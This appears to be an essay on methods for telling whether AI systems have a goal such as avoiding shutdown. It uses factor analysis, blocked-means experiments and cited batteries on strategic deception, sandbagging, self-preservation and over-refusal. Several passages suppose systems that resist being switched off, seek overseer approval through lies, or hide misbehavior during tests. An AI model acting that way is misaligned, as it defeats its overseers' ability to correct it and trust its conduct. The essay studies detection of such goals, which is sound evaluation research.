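*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether seven models worked harder for outcomes they preferred. Each pair of prompts set the same task, such as writing an essay or translating from Chinese, but attached a different consequence to success, such as saving lives in one country or another. Judges who couldn't see the consequences then compared the two pieces of work. As the title indicates, the models' preferences didn't lead them to work harder. But a model that already does its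 best on every essay can't do better for a preferred outcome, so finding no difference in this test is weaker evidence against a goal than finding that a model doesn't try another way to reach the goal when the first is blocked.

### Substitution as a habit

A skeptic could object that substitution is a learned habit. Developers train agents to recover from errors, so an agent may try another tool whenever one fails, without steering toward any outcome. In *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, 2025), agents recovered from tool failures in 89.86 percent of cases after training on more than 50,000 recovery examples, compared with 23.75 percent before. They kept 95.2 percent of this performance with tools they had not seen in training, so an agent that switches to an unfamiliar tool may still be following a trained routine.

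Evaluators can separate the two explanations by combining a block with a guarantee of the outcome. In the office example, suppose that in some runs the overseer has already promised never to switch the system off:

| Condition | Rate of B with a goal | Rate of B with a habit of trying something else |
|---|---|---|
| A available, no promise | 25% | 25% |
| A blocked, no promise | 50% | 50% |
| A blocked, promise given | 0% | 50% |

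The system must believe the promise. Evaluators could also add a useless alternative that resembles A, such as leaving a harmless detail out of a different report. A system that tries something similar out of habit would often choose this alternative, while one acting on a goal to keep operating would not.

If a trained routine passed all these tests, the objection would be much weaker. Whether a system has a goal doesn't depend on how it acquired the tendency to change its means. Romeo may have learned to climb walls as a boy, but he still climbs one to reach Juliet. The disagreement is about how widely the system can substitute one means for another, which experiments can test.

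### Naming the means in advance

After a block, some behavior will nearly always become more common. If evaluators measured 37 behaviors, as Petrova and Burden did, and tested each at the 5 percent level, about two would seem to change by chance. Evaluators could easily invent a story in which either one helps a system keep running. They therefore need to list the goal's equifinality set before the experiment, along with behaviors that they expect not to change.

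A list can also be too short. If a system turns from A to some means C that nobody recorded, B doesn't rise and the evaluators wrongly conclude that there is no goal. Even when the list is complete, many alternatives dilute the effect. The table assumes that half of the systems have the goal and each uses one of several means with equal chance:

| Number of means | Rate of each before the block | Rate of each remaining means after blocking one | Correlation between any two before the block |
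|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | −0.33 |
| 3 | 16.7% | 25% | −0.20 |
| 5 | 10% | 12.5% | −0.11 |
| 10 | 5% | 5.6% | −0.05 |

With two means, about 55 independent trials in each condition would usually be enough to detect the rise. With five, evaluators would need about 2,500. A better design blocks all the listed means except one, because the rate of the remaining one then rises to 50 percent regardless of how many were listed.

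If evaluators block every means a system has of reaching a goal, its behavior can't show whether it has that goal. McClure, Densley and colleagues (2001), in *Constraints on equifinality*, argue that goals are good explanations only for outcomes a person can control. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes a related criticism of behavioral measures that compare an agent with the best it could do. If a mouse can't reach the cheese whatever it does, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy, so such a measure counts the mouse as fully directed at the cheese.

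## From a common cause to a goal: the risk of reification

Suppose evaluators have shown that one cause inside a system produces all nine results of the example battery. Strengthening this cause raises every score in proportion to that score's loading, regardless of the test's judge or format. The cause could still be carelessness or a ruthless persona, so calling it a goal to keep operating requires separate evidence.

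### Gould's charge against general intelligence

Reification means treating an abstraction as a real thing. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused intelligence researchers of this error in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He argued that general intelligence is only a mathematical summary of the correlations between tests, and that psychologists had mistaken it for an entity in the brain and then used it to rank people.

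Gould pointed out that measurements can correlate strongly for no interesting reason. Over ten years, his age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, his pet turtle's weight and the average distance between galaxies all increased. These five measurements would have a very strong first principal component, although nothing causes all of them.

He also argued that a general factor can disappear when researchers describe the same data differently, as Louis Thurstone had done with intelligence tests. Here are two descriptions of four tests from the example battery:

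| Tests | General factor | Contrast factor | Shutdown factor | Access factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two shutdown tests | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Two access tests | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

The general and contrast factors give a correlation of 0.52 between tests of the same behavior and 0.20 between tests of different behaviors. The shutdown and access factors give exactly the same correlations. An evaluator could therefore describe these systems as having one general tendency or two separate ones.

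Experiments can answer this part of Gould's charge. If changing one thing inside a system moves all nine scores in fixed proportions, the factor is more than a summary of the scores. But an evaluator can still give the factor a name that goes beyond the evidence. If one switch controls every light in a house, the switch is a common cause, but that is no reason to think that anything has the goal of keeping the house bright.

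### Realism and instrumentalism

Realists reply that science often has to assume causes that nobody can observe directly. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, call a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A correlation between the scores and the attribute is not enough. Children's shoe size correlates with their reading ability because both increase with age, but measuring feet isn't a valid reading test. By this definition, a shutdown test is a valid measure of a goal to keep operating only if some systems have that goal and its strength affects how they respond.

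In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom and colleagues argue that latent-variable models can't be interpreted consistently unless the latent variable is real. If they are right, an evaluator who uses such a model has already assumed that the latent variable exists, but still has to find out what it is.

Instrumentalists care only whether a factor is useful for prediction. A stock market index is a good guide to how most shares have performed, though it doesn't move their prices. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used their three safety factors this way, building a 25-prompt test for each. Each test predicted the full results of new models better than 25 random prompts did, though only slightly better for contextual harm. They also compared models' scores on a 40-prompt test with the same models' earlier scores, and detected 84 percent of the runs in which they had told a model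 to be extremely cautious on every prompt. Both methods would work even if "refusal strictness" were only a convenient summary.

The choice between the two views matters when developers want to change a system. Petrova and Burden suggest that testing a few behaviors could replace running their whole battery, and that training a model on one behavior may improve others. The first suggestion only requires the correlations to hold in new models, but the second requires a common cause inside each model. If the factor merely reflects how much safety training each developer did on every behavior separately, training a model to be honest would not make it better at protecting privacy.

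### Naming a factor after its highest loadings

Researchers usually name a factor after the tests that load most strongly on it. But a test can have a high loading because it contains little random error. Suppose two tests would each load 0.9 on a factor if they had no error. If error makes up 5 percent of the variance in one test and 70 percent in the other, their loadings will be 0.88 and 0.49. An evaluator would probably name the factor after the more precise test, although both tests depend on the factor equally.

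A test's loading also depends on how well the test separates the models. In Petrova and Burden's data, strategic deception loaded 0.963, and the best and worst models' scores differed by more than 3.6 points out of a possible 4. Sandbagging loaded only 0.232, but the average score was 4.83 out of 5, so the models hardly differed. Harder sandbagging scenarios might have produced a much higher loading.

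A factor's name also depends on which tests researchers include. If Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had left out OR-Bench-Hard, the over-refusal benchmark, "harmlessness" would have seemed a natural name for their refusal factor. Their truthfulness factor depends on two benchmarks, and one of them, Do-Not-Answer, actually tests whether models refuse harmful requests.

Even a single test may not measure the behavior it is named for. Petrova and Burden's AI judge and a panel of people gave similar scores to 50 conversations, with a correlation of 0.84. But their agreement on which problematic behaviors had occurred was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model may therefore get a low score for deception when people reading the conversation would object to something else.

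Naming a factor can also lead to a circular explanation. If evaluators infer a self-preservation factor only because some systems resist shutdown, the factor can't explain why those systems do.

### Scores that the tests don't determine

Even if the one-factor model is correct and evaluators know every loading exactly, a system's scores on nine tests don't determine its position on the factor, because the model has ten unknowns for each system (η and nine ε terms) and only nine scores. The statistician Edwin Wilson noticed this problem, called factor indeterminacy, when he reviewed Spearman's 1927 book on intelligence.

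The best estimate of a factor from the test scores captures a share ρ² of the factor's variance. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, explains that infinitely many different variables fit the same loadings, and that the lowest possible correlation between two of them is 2ρ² − 1. For a one-factor model,

ρ² = S / (1 + S), where S is the sum of λᵢ² / (1 − λᵢ²) over the tests

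With three tests that each load 0.5, every test adds 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3, so S is 1 and ρ² is 0.5. The lowest correlation is then zero. Two variables that have nothing to do with each other could both be "the factor". Other batteries do better:

| Battery | ρ² | Lowest correlation between two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Three tests, loadings 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Nine tests, loadings 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
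| Four tests, loadings 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Nine tests, general loadings 0.6, group loadings 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The last row shows the bifactor version of the example battery. If a system's estimated position on the general factor is one standard deviation above average, its true position has a 95 percent range of about 0 to 2 standard deviations above average. A system that seems to have a strong goal could therefore be average. *How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023) recommends that a factor score share at least 50 percent of its variance with the factor, and preferably 80 or 90 percent. The battery meets the 50 percent minimum but not the preferred level.

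Statisticians disagree about how serious the problem is. David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that it is ordinary uncertainty about an unknown value, which researchers can report like any other uncertainty. Peeters thinks this restates the problem without solving it, and that the solution is to use very many tests, because indeterminacy disappears as the number of tests grows without limit.

The additional tests would have to include new behaviors. If evaluators only added new formats for the same three behaviors, ρ² for the general factor would never exceed 0.81, because the three group factors would not average out. Measuring a factor precisely also doesn't show what it is. A thousand tests might just measure very accurately how blunt each system is.

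### Good conduct is not the absence of a goal

The direction of a factor is arbitrary. Reversing the sign of η and of every loading leaves the correlations unchanged, so the same factor can be read as good conduct or as misconduct. A system's position on the factor is therefore not enough to conclude that systems at one end have a dangerous goal and systems at the other end have none.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems have a goal to keep operating, and 5 percent of the other 900 misbehave out of carelessness. Systems with the goal misbehave in tests unless they hide it:

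| Share of systems with the goal that hide it | Share with the goal among systems that misbehave | Share with the goal among systems that behave well |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69% | 0% |
| 40% | 57% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 18% | 9.5% |

If 90 percent of systems with the goal hide it, good behavior lowers the probability that a system has the goal only from 10 to 9.5 percent. Misconduct is also weak evidence, because most of the systems that misbehave in that case are careless.

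Good conduct can also result from a goal. A system whose goal is its overseer's approval might be honest and cooperative in all nine tests, but it would have no reason to stay honest once a lie earned more approval.

### Five labels for one factor

The same factor can support several labels. The table applies five of them to the general factor that Petrova and Burden found:

| Label | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or missing |
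|---|---|---|
| Capability | Factor scores correlate at 0.72 with a capability index | Mistral Large 3 scored lower overall than the smaller Mistral Small 3.2 |
| Compliance with training | Models from the same developer score alike | Nobody has tested the same models before safety training |
| Answering style | One AI judge scored every response | The judge's scores agreed well with people's |
| Persona | An honest, careful character would do well on most of the tests | The battery has no tests of traits that fit a persona but serve no goal |
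| A goal to keep operating | Strategic deception, which could serve this goal, loads 0.963 | Self-preservation has a loading near zero |

Several labels may be partly right, and capability may matter more for some behaviors than for others. Petrova and Burden cite research using the MASK benchmark that found no correlation between honesty and general capability.

A goal to keep operating has the least support of the five, but the data don't exclude other goals. For example, a goal of winning the judge's approval would fit the same loadings.

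Petrova and Burden write in their abstract that alignment behaves as a "unified construct", but later concede that developers who train for different objectives in similar ways could have produced the pattern. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call their factor names "not necessarily validated constructs" and want evidence that the factors agree with other measures and predict other behavior before anyone bases important safety claims on them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' wording is safer, because readers could easily take "unified construct" to mean one thing inside each model.

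### Tests that fit the theory but not the behavior

Scores can correlate just as a theory predicts and still be a poor guide to behavior. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 language models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They then compared the answers with what the models did in related tasks:

| Questionnaire | Task | What the researchers measured |
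|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Write reference letters for men and women | Stereotypical differences in word choice |
| Racism | Recommend neighborhoods in ten American cities to white and Black users | Difference in the neighborhoods' prosperity |
| Morality | Advise people facing moral dilemmas | How often the advice followed each moral value |

The questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. Sexism correlated with racism at 0.47, respect for authority with a protective form of sexism at 0.43, and concern for fairness with hostile sexism at −0.37. With 17 models, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant by the usual two-sided test, so none of these is. An evaluator could still have taken the pattern as evidence that the questionnaires measured real attitudes.

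The correlations between questionnaire scores and behavior were weak or negative for all three topics. For sexism and racism, the models with the lowest questionnaire scores tended to behave worst. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, got a low sexism score but often used words such as "warm" and "generous" in its letters for women.

Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women or Black people may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. If so, a factor based on the questionnaires would mostly measure how well a model recognizes a sensitive question, and "prejudice" would be the wrong name for it.

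The tasks are imperfect measures of prejudice too. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, recommended almost equally prosperous neighborhoods to white and Black users, while the 12B version recommended much more prosperous ones to white users. The small model may just not know which neighborhoods are prosperous, rather than being fairer. The study also used only one task for each subject and excluded one model from this comparison because it didn't follow the instructions well enough. Still, the results are a good reason to check any label against behavior outside the battery.

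### When the word "goal" is justified

A system's goal shows in how it changes its means to reach an outcome, so no single part of the network has to store the goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly held that a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict its behavior by assuming that it does. An evaluator can therefore attribute a goal to a system without reifying it, provided that the goal predicts behavior better than the other labels do.

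For the example battery, the following evidence would justify calling the common cause a goal to keep operating:

1. Before the experiment, the evaluators name the outcome and list the behaviors that should and shouldn't serve it.
2. When they block one means, the system turns to another, including means that don't resemble anything in the battery.
3. When they credibly guarantee that the system will keep operating, all these behaviors become less common, although nothing prevents them.
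4. The same results appear when the system plays a different role or works on a different kind of task.
5. The system could have used the alternatives, and it understood the guarantee. Otherwise, a negative result isn't informative.

The first three results would be strong evidence that capability, answering style and compliance with training are not complete explanations. Greater capability might help a system find another means, but it would not explain why the system stops when its operation is guaranteed. The fourth result is needed to rule out a persona that has the goal only while the system plays it. If the results held in only one role, the evaluators could still report a goal, but they would have to attribute it to the system in that role.

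Evidence from inside the network would also help. Suppose researchers found an internal representation of whether the system will be switched off, and changing it altered all nine behaviors as we would expect if the system had that goal. This would be much better evidence for the goal than a direction that merely increases misbehavior, since a direction for carelessness could do that too.

Evaluators should also limit the claim to the situations they tested. If a system protects its operation in coding sessions, and nobody has tested it elsewhere, the evidence supports a goal only in coding sessions. Evaluators would still have to test whether the system would pursue the same goal while running a hospital's scheduling software.
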